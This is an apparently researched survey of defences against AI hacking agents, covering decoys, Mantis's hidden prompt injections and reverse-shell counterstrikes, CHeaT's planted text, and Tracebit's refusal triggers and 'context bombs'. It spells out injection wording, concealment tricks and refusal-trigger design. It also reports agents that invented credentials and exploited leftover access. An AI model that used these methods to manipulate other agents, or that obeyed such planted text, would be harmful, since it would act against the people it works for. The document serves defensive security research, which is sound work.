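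Tests with working agents suggest that recognizing a decoy matters more after contact than before it. *AgentLSD* (2026) describes runs in which agents with hacking tasks could encounter decoy pages and fake credentials. DeepSeek-V4 requested at least one decoy in 57% of the runs that contained traps, GPT-OSS 120B in 47% and Gemma-4 31B in 39%. But DeepSeek coped better than GPT-OSS overall. It would try a decoy, reason a little more about the result and move on after about four steps, while GPT-OSS typically spent about 14 steps on decoys and rarely recovered.

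So an agent can take the bait without being fooled for long. *AgentLSD* notes that a request to a decoy shows that the agent contacted it, but not that the agent believed it was real. The researchers' reading of the logs suggested that DeepSeek and Gemma often recognised the deception. Roh and colleagues found something similar with Claude Opus 4.8, which attacked 73% of the traps in Horizon3's questionnaire but never reported a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs against live applications with decoys. ARTEX sometimes did. A decoy may therefore still alert a defender to a model that isn't misled by the false information.

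### Whether stronger models resist better

Horizon3 concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. In its best example, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and attacked 68%. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest attack rate, at 61%, followed by Foundation-Sec 8B, a small model specialised for security, at 63%. All 21 models attacked traps at a rate well above the human average.

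On the same chart, newer versions of Claude Opus and GPT attacked fewer of the traps than older ones. Claude Opus fell from 92% in version 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT fell from 82% in version 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. Kimi K2.5, however, attacked 92%, more than the older K2 Thinking. These are too few models to establish a trend, but they suggest that comparing all 21 at once could hide improvement within a family.

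Live tests give more reason to expect agents to get better at resisting deception. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers seven models that attacked a cloud computing account. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has little reason to exaggerate how well attackers resist them. When it combined nine kinds of deception, GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models reached no objectives in 40 runs. OpenAI's Astra reached at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, and Claude Opus did so in 3 of 10. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Horizon3's study was published before Astra was released.

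Even Astra, which succeeded, worked for 81 minutes on average, compared with 9 minutes when the account held only ordinary decoys, and completed fewer than half as many objectives. I think the best explanation is that stronger models still touch bait but are better at returning to the real target. If so, decoys will probably remain useful as alarms for longer than as obstacles.

### Where people and agents differ

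Researchers have given both groups the same test only for suspicion, and the result is less clear than the headline figures suggest. Warnings seem to hamper both. Tularosa's warned participants made the least progress when decoys were present, and Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that telling AI agents about possible deception can sharply reduce full compromises in Tracebit's tests. hrbrmstr notes that this is hard to reconcile with Honeyquest, where suspicion apparently changed little. One possible reason is that an agent on a live system can spend its time investigating or avoiding suspicious items, while a model answering a questionnaire can only mark a line or leave it unmarked.

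Models don't get tired or frustrated the way people do, but nobody has shown that this makes agents harder to trap. A person who gets bored and leaves a decoy may be better off than an agent that stays. hrbrmstr describes watching frustrated human attackers retype commands, with typos, to work out why a fake router wouldn't respond properly. GPT-OSS did something similar in *AgentLSD* when it kept requesting decoy pages. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) argued in July that agents "don't stay distracted for long", but Tracebit's October results include the 81-minute runs by Astra.

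The claim that people fear exposure and agents don't is based mostly on reasoning, not evidence. The reasoning is that a criminal can go to prison and a model can't, although the model's operator can. Operators can also tell an agent to be stealthy. Tracebit did so in its July tests, but no agent in the environment with decoys completed an attack without setting off an alarm. The instruction wasn't enough to prevent detection, but the tests had no human group with the same instruction for comparison. The Tularosa participants, who didn't risk prison either, also all set off alarms.

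An agent usually loses less than a person does by wasting a step. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) argues that AI reduces the effort an attacker needs for each additional piece of reasoning, which would make it rational to try bait that a person would skip. But wasted steps still add up. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who must divide a limited budget across many machines, some of them fake. When a machine looks suspicious, the agent must either continue or move to another. They found that agents could use a honeypot detector to allocate the budget effectively and compromise real machines. Suspicion did affect the agents' actions in this study, because they had a policy for acting on it and could waste their budget by ignoring it.

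Memory could help either the attacker or the defender. Tracebit argues that AI can read enough of a company's data to notice decoys that don't fit, such as a password last used six months ago. A person might never check for such details. But an agent's record of the job can also preserve a false discovery, as with ARTEX's shared graph. Honeyquest removed memory altogether, and neither argument is backed by a direct comparison between agents and people.

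Copies of an AI model respond to decoys more uniformly than human intruders do, and this difference could matter most to defenders. Tularosa's participants reacted to decoys in different ways, some becoming cautious and others reckless, and the amount of traffic they sent varied most in the group that faced decoys without a warning. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so a decoy that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others. Their behaviour still varies, as Claude Opus's 3 successes in 10 runs show, and it can change with a different harness or prompt. But a defender could test a decoy against a particular model many times before an attack, which is impossible with a particular human intruder. Attackers can run the same tests, and if they find a reliable way to avoid a decoy, they can give it to every copy at once.

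## Mantis: instructions hidden in a decoy's replies

When an intruder interacts with a decoy, Mantis sends instructions back to the intruder's language model, whereas an ordinary decoy has already served its purpose by then. Pasquini and colleagues released Mantis as open-source software that runs on the machine it protects, next to the real services. It consists of a few decoys and an *injection manager*, a program that writes the instructions and prepares whatever the agent will find if it follows them.

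The protected machine has a real flaw that the defender hasn't found and so can't fix. The attacker starts with only the machine's address, and Mantis has to attract the agent before the agent finds the flaw.

### An easier target than the real one

Most of the experiments used one of two decoys. The first is an FTP (file transfer) server that accepts anyone who logs in as "anonymous". The second is a web login page vulnerable to SQL injection. It displays a database error message, which hackers recognise as a sign of this flaw.

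Both mistakes are common in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into practice machines to retrieve a secret string called the flag. These competitions are a major public source of the hacking knowledge in language models, so Pasquini and colleagues expected models to favour targets that resemble the practice machines. They compare the decoys to Nikolaas Tinbergen's idea, from his research on animal behaviour, of a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated imitation that an animal prefers to the real thing.

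Mantis can further exaggerate a decoy's weaknesses through the *banner*, the short text containing a service's name and version. Honeypots have long used the banners of outdated, vulnerable software. Mantis can also add a hidden note about a particular flaw, such as a remark beside a web server's version number that SQL injection has been detected. Pasquini and colleagues concede that this may not count as prompt injection, because the note doesn't instruct the agent to do anything. The note is false evidence that works if the agent accepts it as true.

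### Instructions that arrive after the break-in

Mantis sends instructions only after the agent has exploited the decoy. On the FTP server, an anonymous login counts as exploitation, and Mantis sends the instructions directly after the message confirming the login. If the agent doesn't act on them, Mantis sends them again when the agent lists or downloads files. On the web page, an agent that bypasses the login with SQL injection finds the instructions on the page that opens. If the agent copies the database instead, it finds only the instructions there.

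One reason to wait is to check the visitor's intentions, since someone who exploits a flaw probably means harm. SQL injection is much stronger evidence of this than an anonymous FTP login, which has long been a normal way for anyone to use public file archives. The other reason is that Pasquini and colleagues found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress. An agent that has just broken in will keep trying to complete the attack.

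The instructions are also invisible to most people. Terminal programs, which display text-based sessions, use formatting codes for things like colour and bold type, and Mantis puts a code that hides text in front of the instructions. On web pages it also places them inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. A clerk at the freight company who logs in to the FTP decoy by mistake sees an ordinary login message. A language model receives the raw text, including the hidden part, and the formatting codes didn't seem to affect how the tested agents behaved.

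This also helps against a human attacker who looks around before sending in an agent. The agent itself can still read the instructions and could report them. A harness that strips formatting codes would also leave the instructions visible in the operator's log.

### Why praise worked better than "ignore previous instructions"

A Mantis payload combines an execution trigger with target instructions. The trigger congratulates the agent ("Great, you've almost compromised the target") and presents the target instructions as the last step of the break-in. Pasquini and colleagues observed that this worked better than telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, but they give no measured comparison. They attribute the difference to the momentum the agent has built up while exploiting the decoy.

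The content of the trigger probably matters too. An agent that obeys an order to ignore previous instructions abandons its operator's goal, and developers train models to distrust that kind of wording. The congratulation leaves the goal in place and makes a false claim about how to reach it, although it is odd for advice on breaking into a server to come from that server. If the claim were true, following the instructions would serve the operator, so the agent is acting on a false belief at least as much as it is obeying someone other than its operator.

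An independent experiment from the same month had similar results. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel and Weller (2024) planted text in the banner of an SSH server that nobody could log in to, so an agent encountered it during its first scan. They tried three kinds of text on agents running Llama 3 405B, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o, with three attempts per setup. Telling the agent to stop because its actions were wrong worked in one of nine attempts, while directly ordering it to run a command worked in all nine. The third kind of text described the server as vulnerable and pointed the agent to a trap disguised as an exploit script.

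The researchers repeated the tests after warning the agents that scan results might contain a prompt injection. GPT-4o refused the direct order every time, but it still downloaded and ran the fake exploit in all three attempts. The other two models kept obeying the direct order despite the warning. Although three attempts is very few, the GPT-4o result suggests that an agent can learn to reject commands from a target and remain vulnerable to false information that seems to serve its goal.

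Mantis's triggers have to be short, because some FTP clients expect short messages from the server. They also use plain language, since the defender doesn't know which model will read them. The injection manager picks one at random from a handwritten collection, which makes the payloads harder to predict. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a later version could first identify the model and then generate a trigger for it.

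### The counterstrike

The more aggressive of Mantis's two goals is to open a *reverse shell* on the attacker's computer. A reverse shell is a connection from a compromised machine to someone else's machine that lets that person run commands on the compromised one. Simply giving the agent the command that opens this connection proved unreliable, because the command is easy to recognise as malicious and a model may refuse it.

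Mantis therefore hides the command from the agent. The injection manager puts it in a file on a small web server running on the protected machine, and the payload contains an instruction to download and run the file in one step. The manager also starts a program that waits for the connection. When one arrives, this program runs a test command to check that it works, and a person or an automated system can then take over. The file could contain any other program, since the agent runs it without reading it.

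An agent that reads a script before running it is more likely to avoid the trap. In Heckel and Weller's tests, Llama tended to read the fake exploit script after downloading it and ran out of steps before it could run it. The attacker can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little of value in it, so the defender gains much less from the connection. Later designs for reaching the attacker's machine don't use planted instructions. Whether a defender may lawfully use any of them is a separate question.

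### The endless file system

Mantis's milder goal is to keep the agent busy. The payload directs it to a second, hidden FTP server, which generates new folders inside every folder the agent opens, with names like "db_backups" and "root_certificates". Each listing contains a hidden message that the data needed to compromise the target must be there somewhere.

FTP suits this purpose because it offers few commands. Over SSH, an agent could search the whole disk and discover that the file it wants doesn't exist. Pasquini and colleagues prevented this by having the decoy answer "command not found" to everything except listing and changing folders. In the FTP version, the tested agents kept going deeper into the folders, and none backtracked or abandoned its chosen path.

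The trap can also raise the attacker's bill by making the model read more. The researchers first tried filling the folders with large files of random but human-looking text. This didn't work well because an agent had to leave the FTP session to read a downloaded file, and sometimes it moved on to another task. Longer folder listings were more reliable. The server can return thousands of folders at a time, and the agents kept exploring them even though a person would find such a listing absurd.

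How much this costs depends on how the harness handles memory. Suppose that each listing contains $L$ tokens and the agent spends ten rounds in the trap. If the harness sends the model every earlier listing again at each step, the model reads

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 55L$$

tokens of listings in total. If it sends only the latest one, the model reads $10L$. In a test with GPT-4o that ended after ten rounds in the trap, the cost rose with the number of folders, while the number of calls to the model stayed about the same. The most expensive agent was one that repeats its recent results in every prompt. An agent that summarises them cost less, and the cheapest was one that cuts off its prompt at a fixed length. An attacker could therefore avoid much of the extra cost by changing the harness, without having to recognise the trap.

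### Two attacks on Dancing

Dancing, a Windows machine on the hacking practice site HackTheBox, has a real flaw in its file-sharing service, which doesn't properly check who is connecting. In one recorded attack on Dancing, Mantis had added the fake web login page, and the agent was PentestGPTAuto, an automated version of PentestGPT. After several failed attempts, the agent got past the login page with SQL injection. It then followed the payload hidden in the page that opened, and a reverse shell opened on the machine it was attacking from.

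In another attack on Dancing, the defense failed within five commands. The agent scanned all the machine's ports, fetched the decoy's web page and tried an SQL injection on the login form. The injection didn't work, and instead of trying again, the agent scanned the file-sharing service for known flaws and connected to a shared folder there, which was the real way in. It never received the instructions because it never exploited the decoy.

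Mantis failed in the experiments mainly because agents often got the SQL injection wrong at first by writing a malformed command, and after enough failures they tried something else. A clumsy attacker can therefore escape by accident. The researchers separately tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It fell for the web decoy's counterstrike in 8 of 10 runs on each machine, and its runs lasted 12 to 15 rounds on average. The same agent running on GPT-4 fell for it in 9 or 10 of 10 runs and needed only five or six rounds.

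### The main experiment

Pasquini and colleagues used the three attacking agents whose code they could obtain. They gave PentestGPT a module that turns its advice into commands. AutoPenAgent already ran autonomously and kept notes on a scratchpad. HackingBuddyGPT was built to gain extra privileges on a machine after getting in, and they adapted it to carry out whole attacks. All three ran on GPT-4o, and the first two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

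The targets were Dancing and two other HackTheBox machines rated "very easy", Redeemer and Synced. Redeemer has a database with badly configured authentication, and Synced has a file-copying service that allows anonymous access. Each test used one decoy and one goal, and the researchers ran every setup ten times. An agent had 30 rounds and could run several commands in each.

The attacker won if the agent captured the flag within those 30 rounds. The defender won if the agent missed the flag and fell for the chosen trap, either by opening a working reverse shell or by staying in the endless file system until its rounds ran out. If the agent missed the flag but avoided the trap, neither side won.

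The table pools the results across agents, models and machines.

| Setup | Runs | Agent captured the flag | Defender won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 150 | 134 (89%) | – |
| FTP decoy, counterstrike | 150 | 0 | 99% |
| FTP decoy, endless file system | 150 | 5 (3%) | 95% |
| Web decoy, counterstrike | 150 | 6 (4%) | about 90% |

Pasquini and colleagues put the defender's overall success rate at about 95.4% and the attacker's at under 3%. Combining the results of the individual setups gives just under 95% for the defender. The FTP decoy did better than the web page because logging in anonymously is much easier than SQL injection. With the same decoy, the counterstrike did slightly better than the file system because it needs the agent to make only one mistake, while the file system has to keep the agent occupied for the rest of the run.

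In the baseline runs without Mantis, the agents usually broke in. PentestGPTAuto captured the flag in 56 of 60 runs. The other two agents also did well on Redeemer and Synced but did worse on Dancing, where AutoPenAgent with Claude and HackingBuddyGPT with GPT-4o each succeeded in only 6 of 10 runs.

### What the numbers can support

The experiment is strong evidence that these agents followed planted instructions, since a reverse shell was very unlikely to open otherwise. It is weaker evidence that the counterstrike protects a machine. The counterstrike runs seem to have ended as soon as the shell opened, typically after four to eight of the 30 rounds. If a run had continued, the agent might still have captured the flag, unless the defender used the connection to stop it. The file-system results are more informative about protection, because those agents used up their remaining rounds in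 the trap.

Pasquini and colleagues also did not test a decoy that sent no instructions, so some of the fall in captured flags may come from adding a tempting fake service to a machine with one real weakness. A plain decoy might have kept an agent busy for a while, though it could hardly have trapped one for the rest of the run or opened a shell.

The 450 defended runs across three machines may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. With GPT-4o, PentestGPTAuto's runs averaged 4.3 rounds against the FTP counterstrike and 5.3 against the web decoy, and these averages were the same on Dancing, Redeemer and Synced. The agent probably went to the decoy first in most runs and barely touched the rest of the machine, so it mattered little which machine it was attacking.

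Pasquini and colleagues chose very easy machines, which they argue are the hardest test of the defence. An agent that can get in through the real flaw in five rounds gives the decoy little time to attract it. On a difficult machine, the agent would probably fail even without Mantis, and Mantis would get credit for the failure. They checked this with two harder machines, Chemistry and Cicada, where PentestGPTAuto captured no flags in five undefended attempts on each. With Mantis installed, every attack on them ended in a successful counterstrike.

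The argument holds for an attacker of fixed ability, but an agent that could solve Chemistry on its own might also be better at noticing that a real server wouldn't send it congratulations. No such agent was available to test in 2024. Using a single decoy probably made the defence look weaker than it could be, because the agent that gave up on Dancing's web page might have tried an anonymous FTP login next if there had been a server to accept it.

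None of the attackers expected deception. That may matter a great deal, because Cordeiro and colleagues found that an agent's rate of correctly identifying honeypots rose from 19% to 97% when its prompt explained the signs of one. Mantis is also public, so an attacker can tell an agent to avoid its standard decoys or filter out its standard triggers. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the defence would still be useful if it forced attackers to put a human back in charge, which would make attacks slower and more expensive.

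### Newer models

No one seems to have published a full repeat of the Mantis experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, but the general weakness outlasted the models in the original tests. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that a malicious web server's replies could hijack another AI penetration-testing tool.

The evidence from 2026 is much less favourable. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) describes injections like those in Mantis as mostly ineffective against modern models, because agents can reliably identify them. The paper makes this claim while introducing a replacement technique, and it offers no new test of Mantis. But Pasquini led the work on both, and researchers have little reason to understate how well their own earlier invention works.

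A small test in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) supports it. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacked a server whose replies asked them to report which model they were, using a standard published injection made to look as if it came from the user. None of the 30 runs produced the right answer. In all 21 runs that the researchers analysed for signs of suspicion, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 it also called the machine a trap. The agents kept attacking and told their operators what they had found, so the injection mainly exposed the decoy.

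Yet agents that recognised the injection sometimes responded anyway. Agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, usually an empty message or a made-up name. The injection was also quite unlike Mantis's own, because it interrupted the agent's task with an unrelated request, while Mantis offers the next step of a break-in that has apparently just succeeded. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that included an adaptation of Mantis's counterstrike. The text prevented no attacks, but they put it in web pages without the decoy break-in that normally comes first. So neither test used the combination that Pasquini and colleagues had found most effective in 2024.

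Better-worded injections might still work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that kept rewriting its injections based on the model's responses. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all eventually revealed every secret they had been told to protect, GPT-5.4 and Gemini within ten rounds. Mantis picks from a fixed collection of triggers and can't see the agent's reasoning, so it can't improve its injections in a similar way during an attack. A defender would have to refine them beforehand, on copies of the models that attackers are likely to use.

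## Planted text that hides assets, wastes effort or triggers refusal

Mantis gets an agent to follow planted instructions, but planted text can also disrupt an attack without containing instructions. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) describe 15 ways to interfere with an agent through what it reads, only one of which requires prompt injection. Their free tool, CHeaT, inserts the text where an intruder is likely to find it, such as in log files, file names, web pages and login banners.

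### Cloak, honey and trap

CHeaT has three functions, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues divide into six tactics. A cloak hides something valuable or draws the agent away from it, honey reveals that the intruder is an AI agent, and a trap delays or stops the attack.

| Function | Tactic | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Mislead perception | Plant false beliefs; distort how data reads to a model |
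| Cloak | Divert attention | Give false version numbers; lay trails away from the target |
| Honey | Specialised lures | Plant bait that a skilled person would avoid; plant honeytokens that people and models read differently |
| Trap | Corrupt the model | Flood it with false leads; slow it with huge outputs; send it in circles; plant rare tokens that garble its output |
| Trap | Manipulate its role | Trigger a refusal; inject new instructions |
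| Trap | Force code execution | Get it to run code on the attacker's machine or on the defender's; get it to waste computing time |

The false version numbers exploit a bias that models pick up in training. Hacking tutorials repeatedly cover a few famous flaws, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that models favour those flaws when choosing what to attack. The freight company could plant a fake log entry that lists its encryption software as OpenSSL 1.0.1, an old version known for Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. An agent that reads the entry will probably try Heartbleed, which fails because the server runs a newer version, and while it tries, it isn't looking for the server's actual weakness. Blunter cloaks sometimes worked too. One agent read a statement that the machine had no vulnerabilities and reported that it had found none.

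The honeytokens exploit tokenisation, the step that turns text into the units a model processes. Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, includes invisible copies of ordinary letters, which a model can read as normal text. If the freight company adds "_LLM" in invisible letters to the end of a web address, a person sees and types the short address while a model requests the long one. The company can then tell from the server's log which kind of visitor found the address.

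Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested a similar trick by inserting special characters into a password. They had a person copy the password from a text editor and several models reproduce it, then checked whether the results differed. Some characters distinguished every model from the person. But an agent could avoid detection by writing a script that passes the password straight from the file to the login program, so the model never has to reproduce it.

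Traps that flood an agent with text exploit the fact that a model can read only so much at once and often overlooks details in a long input well before reaching that limit. PentestGPT keeps a list of possible next tasks. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave it a list with one obviously good task, logging in with verified credentials, and kept adding useless ones about invented flaws and ports. At first it always chose the right task. With about 60 tasks on the list, it did so only about 20% of the time, although the right task was still there and the models could have read more than ten times as much text. Long outputs also slow an agent down. In another test, PentestGPT listed more than 2,000 files it could modify. The list stayed in its history, and every later step took about 60 times as long.

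### How well CHeaT worked

The first large test measured how agents responded after reading planted text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 texts and put each in 17 kinds of places, which gave 4,233 items. They showed these to three hacking agents, each running on four models. The defence's average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models.

Most of the techniques rely on false information, and these counted as successful once the false claim entered the agent's running notes, whether or not the agent acted on it. The average is therefore better evidence of what agents accept than of how well the text protects a machine.

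An agent exploring a real network could encounter many planted texts. If each one works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each trap works with probability $p = 0.45$, five traps give about a 95% chance that at least one works. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that with five randomly chosen traps this chance would exceed 95% even against Llama 3.1 70B, the model that resisted best. Such calculations assume the encounters are independent, but an agent that recognises one trap may examine the next more closely.

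In the second test, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without the defence and three times with it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten texts on each defended machine, choosing from the combinations that had worked best. The agent never found a way into a defended machine, which they report as a 100% success rate for the defence.

The undefended runs make that figure less impressive. Without CHeaT, the agent found a way in on 19 of 33 attempts. It never found one on three of the machines, so the defence had nothing to prevent there, and it completed every stage of an attack, up to full control, on only five. The fall from 19 successes to none is still large, but the undefended machines had no added text, so the test can't show how much of the effect came from the design of the traps and how much from the mere presence of extra text.

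### Text on forbidden subjects

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that host models often run separate filters on their input and output. The model and the filters can both react to a subject the user never asked about. If an agent opens a decoy password entry and finds a passage about biological weapons, the model may refuse to continue, or the host may block the request. The harness normally keeps the passage in the history it sends with each later request, so retrying may fail for the same reason.

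Malware authors have used text that triggers refusal against defenders. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a case that targeted AI software for examining suspicious code. CHeaT included the technique as a defense in August 2025, with the example of a login banner that ends in a question about explosives, although Tracebit wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no earlier defensive use.

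Tracebit found triggers that work in the middle of a long attack. By the time an agent reaches the planted text, it has usually read tens of thousands of tokens, and most strings that cause a refusal in a short chat no longer work. Tracebit tested candidate strings on agents doing routine administrative work in a small simulated account and kept the few that still caused refusals. It largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has broken in far enough to find the text is evidently willing to hack. Text about sensitive biology worked best on Western models, and Chinese text about politically sensitive subjects worked best on Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

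The main test had 152 runs in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. In the defended version, one decoy secret contained a trigger. The table shows the results that Tracebit highlights for each model, so the measure varies by model.

| Model | Measure | No decoy | Decoy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
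| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path completed | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Any attack path completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path completed | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Any attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

Some agents completed a minor attack before finding the decoy. The most serious attacks required more exploration, so agents attempting them nearly always read the trigger first.

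The comparison accounts had no decoys, so the test can't separate the text's effect from that of an ordinary decoy. This probably matters little, because agents in Tracebit's October tests reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs against accounts with ordinary decoys. A bigger uncertainty is how much of the effect came from the forbidden subject itself, because Tracebit often combined it with prompt-injection wording, such as an urgent notice addressed to AI assistants, and found that this helped. Similarly, CHeaT's refusal triggers worked on GPT-4o about 33% of the time alone and 71% of the time with injection wording.

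### Models without guardrails

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that refusal triggers only work on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own computers. An attacker who downloads a model avoids the host's filters, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. *Abliteration* makes those refusals less likely by altering the model's internal numbers. If neither safeguard remains, planted text about a forbidden subject won't trigger a refusal.

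A model that is willing to hack may still have guardrails on other subjects. Tracebit had an exemption from Anthropic's usual limits that let it use Opus 4.8 for hacking, but biological text still stopped the model. Political text might also stop the DeepSeek Flash models that many ARTEX users chose, if a Chinese company hosts them. Tracebit's July tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, not Flash.

The first commenter on Schneier's post replied that models without guardrails might be even easier to subvert with other planted instructions, such as ones that make them reveal their own secrets. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a September test of Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, and an abliterated version whose built-in prompt told it to obey only its operator. July's triggers failed on both, but a halt instruction forged to look legitimate stopped both in initial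 tests.

This supports a weaker claim than the reader's. A model without guardrails can still obey planted instructions, but nothing in the test suggests that it does so more readily than the original model. July's triggers also failed on the unmodified model, so their failure doesn't show that abliteration defeats them.

Tracebit also found that the abliterated model reached administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. With 82 runs in total, that works out to one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. The two setups also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that removing a model's guardrails makes it worse at hacking.

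### Nine traps in a cloud account

In October, Tracebit published a larger experiment, with 773 runs by seven models. It tested nine traps that work mainly by deceiving or delaying an agent. Tracebit called them "context bombs", a term that in July had meant refusal triggers. The results below exclude runs that ended in refusals, provider blocks or technical failures, so no refusal counts as a success for the defence.

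Each agent had the same task, a low-privilege AWS login and a two-hour limit. Tracebit scored nine objectives that involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. It tested each trap alone and then all nine together, with about ten runs per model in each condition. The control was better than July's because the baseline accounts already contained ordinary decoys, so the comparison measures what the traps add to them.

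Automated tests like this are easy to get wrong. Tracebit says that while it was building the system, agents noticed that their AWS account was fake, found access left behind by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed. Tracebit now gives every run a blank copy of the account.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* calls the traps staged encryption, HTTP parser pressure, retained-buffer recovery, needlestack, pentest report exposure, grandstanding, lossy password recovery, request pacing and replication. Some create pointless work, such as staged encryption, which gives the agent encrypted material that takes effort to crack. Grandstanding is meant to get the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

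The fake penetration-test report, which labelled genuinely vulnerable resources as decoys, was very effective against some models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the report alone. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early without touching the real targets. Defenders don't write an attacking agent's prompts, as Tracebit pointed out in July, so they can't normally use warnings to make it cautious, but the fake report lets them deliver one.

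The same report failed against Astra, which reached its first objective sooner with the report than without it. A likely reason is that the report also works as a list of vulnerable targets for any agent that doesn't believe the labels.

Other traps delay the attack without preventing it. Staged encryption raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, but the model still reached one in all ten runs. HTTP parser pressure was more effective against GPT-5.6 Cyber, which reached an objective in only four of ten runs. A delay is still useful if someone is ready to respond. In Tracebit's earlier tests, ordinary decoys gave defenders only about eight minutes' notice before an agent did something serious. With all nine traps in place, no agent reached an objective within five minutes, whereas agents did so in 41 of the 71 baseline runs.

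A follow-up suggests that the harness matters as much as the model. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports November tests with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX. Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys or traps, and in 11 of 59 with all nine traps. The overall result was similar to October's, but results for individual models changed much more. Astra fell from 8 successes in 10 runs to none in 10, while GLM rose from 2 in 10 to 5 in 9. With so few runs, some of this may be chance, but a defender can't assume that a trap tested on a model in one harness will work the same way on that model in another.

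### Two headline figures

*‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in the October results, attack success fell by up to 91% and the cost of a successful attack rose 23-fold. Both figures come from Tracebit's report, but they need some explanation.

The 91% is the fall in the average number of objectives reached per run, from 2.48 to 0.23, across all seven models with all nine traps in place. Four of the models reached no objectives at all, so 91% isn't the maximum reduction. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell by about 81%, from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. That figure is probably more useful to a defender with one serious secret to protect.

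The 23-fold figure compares the model bill per objective, which rose from \$1.33 to \$31.10. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Cyber because of incomplete cost records. The bill per objective is

$$\text{cost per objective} = \frac{\text{spending per run}}{\text{objectives per run}}$$

so it rises when agents spend more and also when they achieve less. Astra's average spending went from \$5.55 to \$21.77 per run, and its objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Its cost per objective therefore rose from about \$2.30 to \$19.80, or nearly ninefold. Across all the models, objectives fell about elevenfold while Tracebit puts the rise in model cost at 1.6 to 3.9 times, so most of the 23-fold increase comes from failed attacks.

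The average also counts the money spent running Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, which reached no objectives with all nine traps, as part of the cost of the other models' successes. For an attacker who expects to steal a bank's customer records, \$31 is a trivial sum. Tracebit considers keeping agents away from their objectives more valuable than raising their costs, because some attackers have plenty of time and money.

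### Obedience, belief and curiosity

CHeaT most directly compares giving an agent orders with giving it false information, because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested most techniques with and without injection wording. The wording helped when the aim was to change the agent's objectives, cause a refusal or plant a false belief about the machine. It made most other techniques less effective, often because the model or its host noticed the manipulation. Heckel and Weller's 2024 tests fit this pattern, since GPT-4o rejected direct orders after a warning but still ran a fake exploit.

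A refusal trigger works when its subject sets off the safeguards of the model or its host, even if the agent doesn't follow an order or believe a claim. How long it keeps working therefore depends largely on the companies that set those safeguards. If they got better at distinguishing a user's request from text an agent merely came across, the trigger would stop working and ordinary users would benefit.

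An agent can keep exploring a trap that it has already recognised. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted three files that promised credentials and pointed to one another in a circle. GPT-4o identified the loop but kept going back to "double check" the files. After three rounds it began inventing hidden files, and after eight it invented credentials. GLM behaved similarly in October, when it wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" during one trap.

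Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect false information to stay effective longer than prompt injection. Tracebit argues that it will be very hard to train a model that attacks well and never falls for deception, though it admits it is biased.

False information can also help an agent that doesn't believe it, as Astra's results with the fake report suggest. The freight company could avoid that risk by listing only machines with no real weaknesses, but then the report wouldn't steer agents away from anything important.

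## Decoy systems that absorb an attack as it unfolds

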